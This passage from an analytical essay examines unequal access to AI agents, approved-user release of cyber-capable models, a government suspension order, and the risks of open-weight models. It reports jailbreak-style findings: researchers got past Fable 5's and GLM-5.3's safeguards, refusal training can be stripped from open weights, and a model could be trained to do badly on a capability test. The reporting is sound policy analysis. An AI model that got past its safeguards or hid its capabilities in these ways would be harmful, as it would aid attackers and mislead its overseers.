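Low use could mean that people cannot get an agent, do not know what it could do for them, or would rather not have one, and usage counts do not distinguish between these. Money is clearly a barrier for some. Before the experiment, the average Kenyan business owner in it made a monthly profit of 19,550 shillings, about $140 at the time, so a $20 monthly subscription would have taken about a seventh of it.

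Some people do not use the tool even when it is free. About one in eight of the Kenyan owners who received the adviser never asked it a question, and the share was slightly higher among the stronger owners. Some of these non-users may have had no time or seen no use for it. Given how the weaker owners fared, ignoring the adviser may not have been a mistake.

The best way to find out whether a barrier or a choice keeps people from using an agent is to remove the barrier and see what they do. A library could offer free accounts, show visitors an agent completing a form like theirs, and have someone available to help. Anyone who still declined would have made a real choice, and the library should respect it. The pupils in Tennessee had access but may not have had a demonstration or support, so their low use is weak evidence that they did not want help.

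### Help that goes beyond a lower price

The Kenyan owners got their adviser for free, and the participants in the car negotiation all had the same kind of agent, so changing the price would not have removed the differences between them. Cheaper tokens cannot give users the judgement to reject a bad suggestion, the knowledge of which facts an agent needs, or the practice that late starters have missed. Giving a weaker owner more advice of the same quality could even increase her losses.

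Short lessons have not removed these differences either. Otis and colleagues taught the owners to describe their situation in detail and ask follow-up questions, and warned them that the advice could be wrong. The lesson did not prevent the losses, though the researchers could not measure its effect because everyone with the adviser got it. Owners who already used ChatGPT every week did not benefit measurably more than the others. The participants in the car negotiation had examples and unlimited practice, but their results still varied widely.

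The most convincing success is the customer-support assistant, whose designers built good workers' habits into the tool so that beginners did not have to learn to ask for them. The same approach might work for insurance appeals. An appeals agent could ask every user whether anyone at the insurer had promised cover, list the evidence that successful appeals usually contain, and refuse to file until the user had checked the facts about her health. Sally would then need much less skill. Running a shop would be harder to support this way, because good decisions depend on local details and nobody can collect a set of correct answers.

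For open-ended work, the article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East recommends giving the AI system a user's financial records, adding decision checklists, and warning owners about tactics that destroy their margins. These ideas are sensible and follow from the Kenyan results, but the experiment did not test them. A trial could give half of the owners an adviser that calculates how a discount would affect profit before recommending it, and check whether the weaker businesses still lose money.

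An agent's personality may also need to vary between users. MIT Sloan describes research by Aral and Ju in which an "extroverted" AI improved the performance of Latin American workers and worsened that of East Asian workers. The researchers have founded a company to match people with AI personalities, so they have a commercial interest in the result. If the result is correct, a developer that tests its agent mainly on users in one region could make it worse for people elsewhere without noticing.

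Some users will still need help from a person. The Kenyan study recommends human support for important decisions, especially when the user cannot easily judge the advice. For Sally, that might be a patient adviser who spends 20 minutes reading the appeal before the agent files it. At $30 an hour, the adviser would add $10 to each case, which is more than the computing may soon cost.

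## When the strongest models go only to approved users

Some developers supply their most capable models, or the versions with the fewest safeguards, only to users whom they or a government have vetted. A rural hospital's security team could therefore be unable to get a strong AI agent even if it can afford one and has the skill to direct it. These developers have restricted access mainly because of cybersecurity, since an agent that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in.

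### How approval works

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Customers can use Fable without special permission, while Mythos is only for approved users.

Security teams apply through a scheme that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail. It has had three access tiers since October.

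| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, including writing code that exploits a flaw | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
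| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number, and state that it uses certain account protections. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence that the team does red-teaming professionally. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

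Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply to an approved security researcher. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. It also requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

Anthropic can refuse any applicant, and it reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. Rejected applicants can still use the public models and may reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company.

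OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In June it offered verified defenders GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, and reserved a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work such as authorised test attacks. Buying a contract did not guarantee approval. OpenAI considered each applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor probably favours a company whose software runs on millions of computers over a hospital that protects only its own.

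### From Project Glasswing to Fable 5

Approved-user release was much narrower in the spring. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company did not plan to make generally available. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to secure their own systems and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

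The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run that line five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic reported both flaws, and the maintainers fixed them.

OpenAI responded to similar risks by giving more people access. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adding tiers to its own programme, with a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for users who passed the strictest checks. Anthropic also widened its programme, admitting 150 more organisations on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*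 (2026).

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the government can help choose those partners. Under this arrangement, the government gets access first, then approved organisations, then the public. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

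On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 stayed available for three days.

### The June directive

On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

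Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's smallest, Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had good commercial reasons to play down the researchers' finding, but outsiders could check the comparison with other models.

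Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore it for selected US organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that there were more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day suspension. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, which made Fable 5 slightly less useful than before.

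### Twenty companies get GPT-5.6

OpenAI also released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners, and calls this the first such request before a launch. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder, citing The Information.

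The White House described it differently. When OpenAI prepared to release the model to everyone on 9 July, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). Both accounts could be true in a sense. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, but the request came about two weeks after the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models, and few companies would have felt free to refuse.

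OpenAI complied with the government's limit on access to GPT-5.6, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. The limit covered all three versions, including Luna, the cheap version free ChatGPT users now have. OpenAI reported better cyber abilities in all three, so the government had some reason to include Luna. But Sol was the most capable, and limiting only Sol would have affected ordinary users much less.

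### Why hold a model back

Giving attackers and defenders the same better agent does not necessarily help the defenders, because the two sides are competing. Giving it to defenders first can help, because the flaws they repair stay repaired when attackers get the same model.

Suppose a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it repair 2% of the remaining flaws each day. After 60 days, 1,000 × 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 298 flaws are left. If criminals get an equally good model on day 61, they can find those 298 flaws, whereas they could have found all 1,000 if the model had been released publicly at the start. After 180 days, only 26 would be left. The head start will end when other developers catch up, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long.

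In the same model, the outcome depends heavily on which defenders have access. If 300 of the flaws are in software whose maintainers were left out, 508 flaws remain after 60 days and 318 after 180 days. Even the 180-day figure is higher than the number that would remain after 60 days if every maintainer had been included. Running a narrow programme for longer therefore cannot make up for leaving maintainers out. In practice, Glasswing members also scanned open-source software that others maintain, so some flaws in excluded maintainers' software were still found. But volunteers still had to deal with the reports, and a repair protects only the people who install it.

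Admitting more defenders raises the risk that someone will misuse the model. If each approved organisation had a 0.1% chance of letting this happen, the chance of at least one misuse would be 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. Misuse through a monitored account would usually do limited damage, because the developer could shut the account down. The rising risk still helps explain why a developer might start with 50 organisations and why Anthropic limits its most sensitive tier to 25 people per organisation.

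Public release involves far more users than that. If one user in ten million wanted to carry out a mass attack, a service with 200 million users would have 20 such people. If the model could really help those 20, what the average user would do with it is irrelevant. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that people could misuse the model to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

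Biology is a harder case than software. A software company can release a fix overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. If a model could help make a dangerous virus, sixty days of access for approved researchers only would do little to prepare the world. The restriction might have to last for years, and it would shut out many people who work on vaccines and drugs.

Releasing a model only to approved users also benefits people who don't have access. A patient may have no use for an agent that finds flaws in operating systems, but she needs the hospital and insurer that hold her medical records to fix the flaws in their systems.

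### Small defenders

The hospital's security team probably could not have gotten access to Mythos Preview in April. It maintained no software that others depended on, and the launch partners included some of the largest companies in the world. Anthropic offered the partners up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, the attempt that costs $24 on Mythos 5.2 would have cost $75.

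Access is much better now. A security worker at the hospital can apply for Defense Access from a $20 Pro plan and hope for an answer in two days, although she has to buy usage credits to run Mythos. But individuals could not apply for Mythos until October, six months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, and the free plan is still excluded. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. These precautions are sensible because a stolen key would give a criminal the same access as the hospital, but a hospital with one technician will find them harder to implement than a bank will.

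The rules for offensive testing are harder for small suppliers to meet. A self-employed tester whose firm has no recognised credential cannot get Red Team Access unless she finds a second certified tester. A large company can qualify with an annual report on its security programme, evidence of who its testers are and what they have done, and confirmation that it authorises each test. Anthropic has to check that people who want help with attacks are genuine, and asking for paperwork is a reasonable way to do it. But this favours organisations that already produce such paperwork, and small businesses may rely on testers who don't produce it.

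One way to help them is to give them the model's findings without access to the model itself. Since August, Mythos has been able to scan a business customer's code in Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for finding flaws, and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who receives only a repair or an alert cannot steer the model towards an attack. The company also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. For the hospital, a list of repairs is probably more useful than a model that its one technician has no time to direct. But Claude Security was limited to Enterprise customers at the time, so the hospital would have needed a business contract or another supplier's product.

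### Users in other countries

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. As written, the June directive excluded security staff at a hospital in France and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, while an American criminal could have kept his account. Anthropic treated them all alike only because it could not tell Americans from foreigners.

Security concerns could justify a brief emergency measure against particular countries, but they are weak grounds for excluding every foreigner. American police can arrest someone in Ohio more easily than someone in a country that shelters hackers, and some governments carry out attacks themselves. A passport is also easier to check than a person's intentions. But a determined foreign agency can probably find an American to open an account, while an honest hospital abroad will obey the rule. Software is also shared across borders, so leaving a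 foreign maintainer without help exposes American users too.

The directive created problems for employers too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A company with staff from 30 countries might have to find out each person's citizenship before letting them use an agent, then give some of them worse tools for the same job. Project Glasswing's international partners had passed Anthropic's earlier checks, but they still had to wait after selected US organisations regained Mythos 5.

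The Cyber Verification Program has a better approach because it checks who applicants are and what they do, and citizenship is not among its listed conditions. It would still disadvantage people from countries with poor business registries or few recognised certificates, but it is easier to fix those gaps than to change one's nationality.

### Criteria that nobody can check

A hospital can read Anthropic's conditions and work out which document it lacks, but the government's test for a covered frontier model is classified. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that under the executive order, developers get the results only "as appropriate", with no deadlines for a response and no defined standard for the designation. Developers can therefore do little to challenge a designation, and their customers, who have to wait for access, know even less about it.

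Some secrecy about the test is reasonable, because publishing it could show attackers which abilities to look for and let a developer train a model to do badly on it. But neither reason justifies hiding how the government chose the customers for GPT-5.6. It could publish the kinds of organisation it considers and its reasons for refusing them without revealing anything about the test. If officials approve customers one by one and give no reasons, outsiders cannot tell a security judgement from a favour to a political ally. Nothing in the record of GPT-5.6 shows such a favour, but a rejected company could not rule one out.

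### Commercial favour for partners

Glasswing's first partners also included CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and got the model months before many of their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage in the industry, and that AI companies now help decide who has it. Elisity, which sells software for dividing up networks, advertises that it was the first company of its kind to announce a place in Anthropic's verification programme.

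There were good reasons to choose large partners. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, the repair reaches hundreds of millions of devices, so even a programme that aimed only to reduce harm would have included them. Security vendors have a claim too because they protect many clients, but their competitors have the same claim. If three firms can offer flaw-finding that a fourth cannot match, the fourth will lose some customers and may not win them back even after it gets access.

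Anthropic has since reduced this advantage. Any organisation with Defense Access can now apply to build the model into a defensive product, as long as its customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on applications in about a week. OpenAI's June rules, by contrast, allowed only internal use. That stopped approved firms from reselling their access, but it also kept the benefits from small customers who depend on other firms' products.

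GPT-5.6's preview raised a broader concern because the partners could use the model for more than security. For 13 days, about 20 companies had a stronger agent for programming and research than anyone else could buy from OpenAI. In *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked how to get early access "without being a f500 or famous person" ("f500" refers to the Fortune 500, a list of large American companies). A 13-day lead is too short to change much in most markets, but if every new model came out this way, the same companies could be slightly ahead most of the time.

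### One model in two versions

Separating Fable from Mythos is meant to avoid the conflict by restricting dangerous uses and leaving the rest of the model open. This seems to work for most tasks. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. In April, a company that wanted an agent to write software or analyse its accounts would have had neither model. Now it can use Fable, and it loses almost nothing by not having Mythos.

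The separation helps much less in the restricted fields. When Fable's filters flag a request about biology, the service sends it to Opus 5, an older and weaker model. Anthropic's results give only a rough idea of the loss. In a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the newer Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A drug researcher whose request goes to Opus 5 with safeguards on probably gets worse results than Opus 5.5's score suggests.

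At one stage, Anthropic limited all biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on an access programme. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through the programme, but a university laboratory without approval is still restricted in much the same way.

Filters also make mistakes, which mostly affect honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Anthropic made Fable 5 block many requests that were probably harmless so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones. This tradeoff can be right when a single missed request could contribute to an epidemic, but it is harder to defend when the request concerns a flaw that any cheap model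 can find.

Better filters block fewer harmless requests. An August update cut the number of biology requests that Fable sent to a weaker model by roughly 85%, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor. In the example, an 85% reduction in mistakes would still leave about 1,500 harmless requests blocked, or 15 for every harmful one. Verification can help the users who are still blocked, because a filter cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one from the request alone.

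The arrangement also depends on how governments react when a filter fails. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently build safeguards that nobody will bypass. If every narrow failure led to a suspension, users could not rely on the public version. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a common scale for judging such failures. It would measure how much a failure adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still require and how easily others could learn the technique. On Anthropic's account, the June finding would score very low on the first measure. The scale would be more credible if people outside the companies applied it, because developers have an interest in low scores.

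Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone only because of its safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. A developer without adequate filters cannot safely release a new model to the public, so it must either withhold the model from all customers or supply only approved ones. If only approved customers had access for several months, a drug company among them could gain a long lead over a competitor without access, even in harmless work.

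## What open-weight models change

A company that cannot get or afford a developer's strongest model can instead use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. In early December 2026, the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot first offered it through its own service on 23 October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company posted the weights in early November.

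### What a download does and does not provide

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw that copy. According to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*, the company plans to retire its older K2 models from its own service by the end of December. A clinic that runs a tool on downloaded K2 weights can keep using the tool, while one that relies on Moonshot's service has to switch models. Similarly, if Fable 5 had been open-weight, the June directive could not have reached copies already in France.

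Someone with a copy of an open-weight model also doesn't need a passport check or a second certified tester. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own tasks, and that the developer cannot change their copy.

The protection against price rises is less direct. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, raised its output prices in August by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. Customers who disliked the new price could look for another company to host the same model. OpenAI's subscribers had no such option when the company planned to cut the allowance on its $200 plan.

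But running a model takes hardware and skill. Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the difficulties of using open models. High computing costs were the most common difficulty, named by 27%, while 24% named maintenance and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Developers got open models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Large companies did little better with open models than small companies did, so money alone does not seem to solve the problem.

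A download also contains only the model, so the user still needs a harness. If Sally's insurer blocks automated visitors, it blocks an open-weight agent too.

### What it costs to run one

Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a hosting company to run it. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives Moonshot's own price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with repeated input at $0.20. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* lists the same input and output prices at an American host. The attempt that cost $24 with the invented model, with 2 million tokens of input and 200,000 of output, would therefore cost

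2 × $2 + 0.2 × $10 = $6.

If 1.8 million of the input tokens were repeated, the cost would fall from $6 to $2.76, before Moonshot's separate charge for storing the text. So $20 buys three attempts without the discount for repeated input and seven with it. GPT-6 Sol, a closed model, also costs $6 for this attempt, so open weights do not guarantee a lower price.

Someone like Sally, with one appeal to file, would save money by paying a host $3 or $6 instead of subscribing for $20. Someone who gives an agent a job every day would pay a host about $83 a month even with the discount, so a $20 plan is better value if its caps allow that much work. The plan also includes an app and a harness, which Sally would need somebody else to supply if she used a host, because hosts mostly sell access for programmers.

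Renting the hardware makes no sense for one person. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page in Dell's catalogue lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable for K3. Assuming each of the server's eight chips rents for $5 an hour, the server costs $40 an hour, or $29,200 for a 730-hour month. Copying the weights onto it at 10 gigabits per second takes 21 minutes and costs $14, and a 50-minute attempt by the agent adds $33.

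The server can work for many people at once, though. At $2.76 an attempt, $29,200 would buy about 10,600 hosted attempts, so renting the server becomes cheaper than paying per attempt at roughly 350 attempts a day. To handle that many, the server would have to generate about 800 tokens a second around the clock, and the renter would have to pay someone to maintain it. A large insurer might have that much work every day, but a household or a small clinic would not.

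Some open models cost far less to use than closed ones. In July, AISI found that on cybersecurity tasks both models could solve every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, although DeepSeek has raised its prices since. A household with a good gaming computer can also run a small model itself. Mozilla found that the best model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader on a general index, a large gap. But in August 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that models for home computers catch up with the strongest ones within about a year.

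### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open model with the first public closed model to reach its score on a general index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

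The lag depends on when someone measures it. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The lag measures how old the open models' abilities are and doesn't predict when an open model will match today's leader, Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for Epoch AI in October, estimates a longer lag in cybersecurity. Estimates from other tests vary.

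| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General index (Raschka, December) | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| General index (Epoch AI, May) | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI, September) | Open models in general | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry, October) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
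| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattack (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |

### Long tasks and unreleased models

Two models that perform almost equally well on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and another 99%, and that a single mistake ruins the task. They would succeed 98% and 95% of the time on a five-step task, but 37% and 13% of the time on a 200-step task. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the difference should be smaller in practice, but weaker agents may also be worse at recovering.

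AISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on short tasks. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, getting only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests, and it could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of its plan.

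Mozilla compared models by the length of tasks their agents complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and found that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. A closed agent can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as an open agent can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If the closed agent's limit is 12 hours, the open agent's is about seven.

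The gap on long tasks can change, however. K3.1 Pro improved most over K3 in work that requires many actions, rising from 13% to 67% on a test of using a computer's command line. On a test of business-software workflows it scored 73%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5's 70%. But in Moonshot's own comparison it scored 38% on scientific computing tasks, against 68% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the gap varies by task, a single overall estimate of the lag is of little use to someone who needs an agent for one kind of work.

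Developers of closed models may also have an advantage that benchmarks capture poorly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that these developers could train directly on user feedback. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines gets less of this feedback. The same article predicts that open models will do well in repetitive automated work, where a company can test one narrow job thoroughly.

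Raschka counted only models that the public could use, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Approved users can also get models before the public does. Ergo's weights came out 175 days after Fable 5, but Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo's users were nearly eight months behind those partners. Developers' own staff may have been even further ahead.

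### The dispute over irreversible release

Supporters of open release value being able to inspect and adapt a model, as well as its low price. AISI researchers use open weights for safety work that requires looking inside a model. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, which Mozilla says has "no commercial market to speak of". AI companies have little reason to serve such a language, but people who can adapt a model do not have to wait for a company to do it.

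The objection to releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot undo it. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline and fixed its filter, but nobody can recall a downloaded model, monitor its users or close a criminal's account. AISI points out that someone with the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Attackers may not even need to change the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked on Claude (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models. But the nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result with the earlier GLM-5.2, which never refused a request in its tests of hacking and risky biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight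 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing hacking data before it released the weights, Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated attacks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It might have done better with the data, but removing the data did not keep its capability well below a level that Anthropic had reserved for approved users in June.

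How much harm follows is less clear. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated attacks but not caused a new kind of disaster. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed a month after its release. A wave of serious flaws then emerged in widely used software, including GitLab, which many programmers use to store their code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

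One of his reasons is that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it. But Epoch AI also found that the model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore expose people who update late, because it shows attackers where to look.

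Restricting Mythos seems to have given defenders useful time, even though anyone could download a comparable model five months later. Mythos 5 came out 148 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. In the earlier example, where defenders start with 1,000 flaws and repair 2% of those remaining each day, only about 50 would be left after 148 days. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open models had already made the debate irrelevant, which seems too strong.

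Open release is easiest to defend when people can already get the same abilities without safeguards, because one more copy adds little danger. The case for it is weakest for the first model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, since five months is not long enough to prepare. Most users would lose little by waiting. For example, someone who wants an independent agent for benefits forms can manage with one that is a few months older. A developer could use the delay to let outsiders test the model. Moonshot waited 12 days, which also gave its own customers a short head start.

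### Licences and export rules

Open weights can still come with conditions. Kimi K3's licence, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), requires any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. K2's licence only required the largest commercial users to display the model's name. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over the new threshold.

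Moonshot therefore keeps some power over the hosts that most people depend on. Seven hosts offered K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter when Moonshot released the weights, but most charged the same price as Moonshot. The licence may be part of the reason, although high computing costs could also explain it. Large hosts can still offer K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud customers can use the model.

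Governments can also affect which models are released next. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through a website, app or API. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

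The exemption protects people who already use published models, but it may leave officials some control over new ones. That control would matter well beyond China. Of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August, eight were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. If the Chinese releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but would soon be outdated. At the pace Mozilla measured, closed agents would handle tasks about four and a half times as long within a year. Users could turn to Ergo, which is about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro.

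### Whose position improves

The smaller a closed agent's lead over open ones, the less its provider can charge. Suppose a finished job is worth $100 to a customer. A closed agent completes it 60% of the time, and a hosted open agent completes it 40% of the time and costs $6 per attempt. The open agent gives the customer an average net gain of $40 − $6 = $34 per attempt, so the customer will pay at most $60 − $34 = $26 for the closed one. Without the open agent, the provider could charge up to $60. If the job is longer and the open agent succeeds only 10% of the time while the closed agent still succeeds 60% of the time, the provider can charge up to $56, almost as much as it could without open competition.

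Open weights protect customers best when a slightly older agent can do the work well and several hosts compete to run it. This is probably true of insurance appeals. But when applicants compete for a flat, one with an open agent is still behind a rival who pays for the newest closed agent.

Open-weight models most help those who own computing capacity. An insurer with its own servers could train an open-weight agent on its past disputes and use it on every claim, with no usage cap and no monitoring by the developer. Sally can download the same weights, but she has no hardware to run them on, so she depends on a host. K3's licence lets Moonshot set terms for large hosts, but that clause would not apply to an insurer that ran the model only for its own claims department.

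## How unequal access could become concentrated power

An insurer whose agents win more disputes has an advantage over its customers, but they can still complain to a regulator, switch to a competitor or vote for stricter rules. Power becomes concentrated when such checks stop working. Unequal access to agents could weaken them if an early lead grows until nobody can catch up, if agents replace the people whose cooperation owners and rulers now need, or if a few developers or officials keep the strongest agents for themselves. Nobody has yet seized power this way, so the argument relies mostly on reasoning about incentives, though there is evidence for some of the steps.

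### What a head start is worth

Suppose that agents' capability doubles every D months and that one user gets each new agent L months before another. At any moment, the first user's agent is

2^(L/D)

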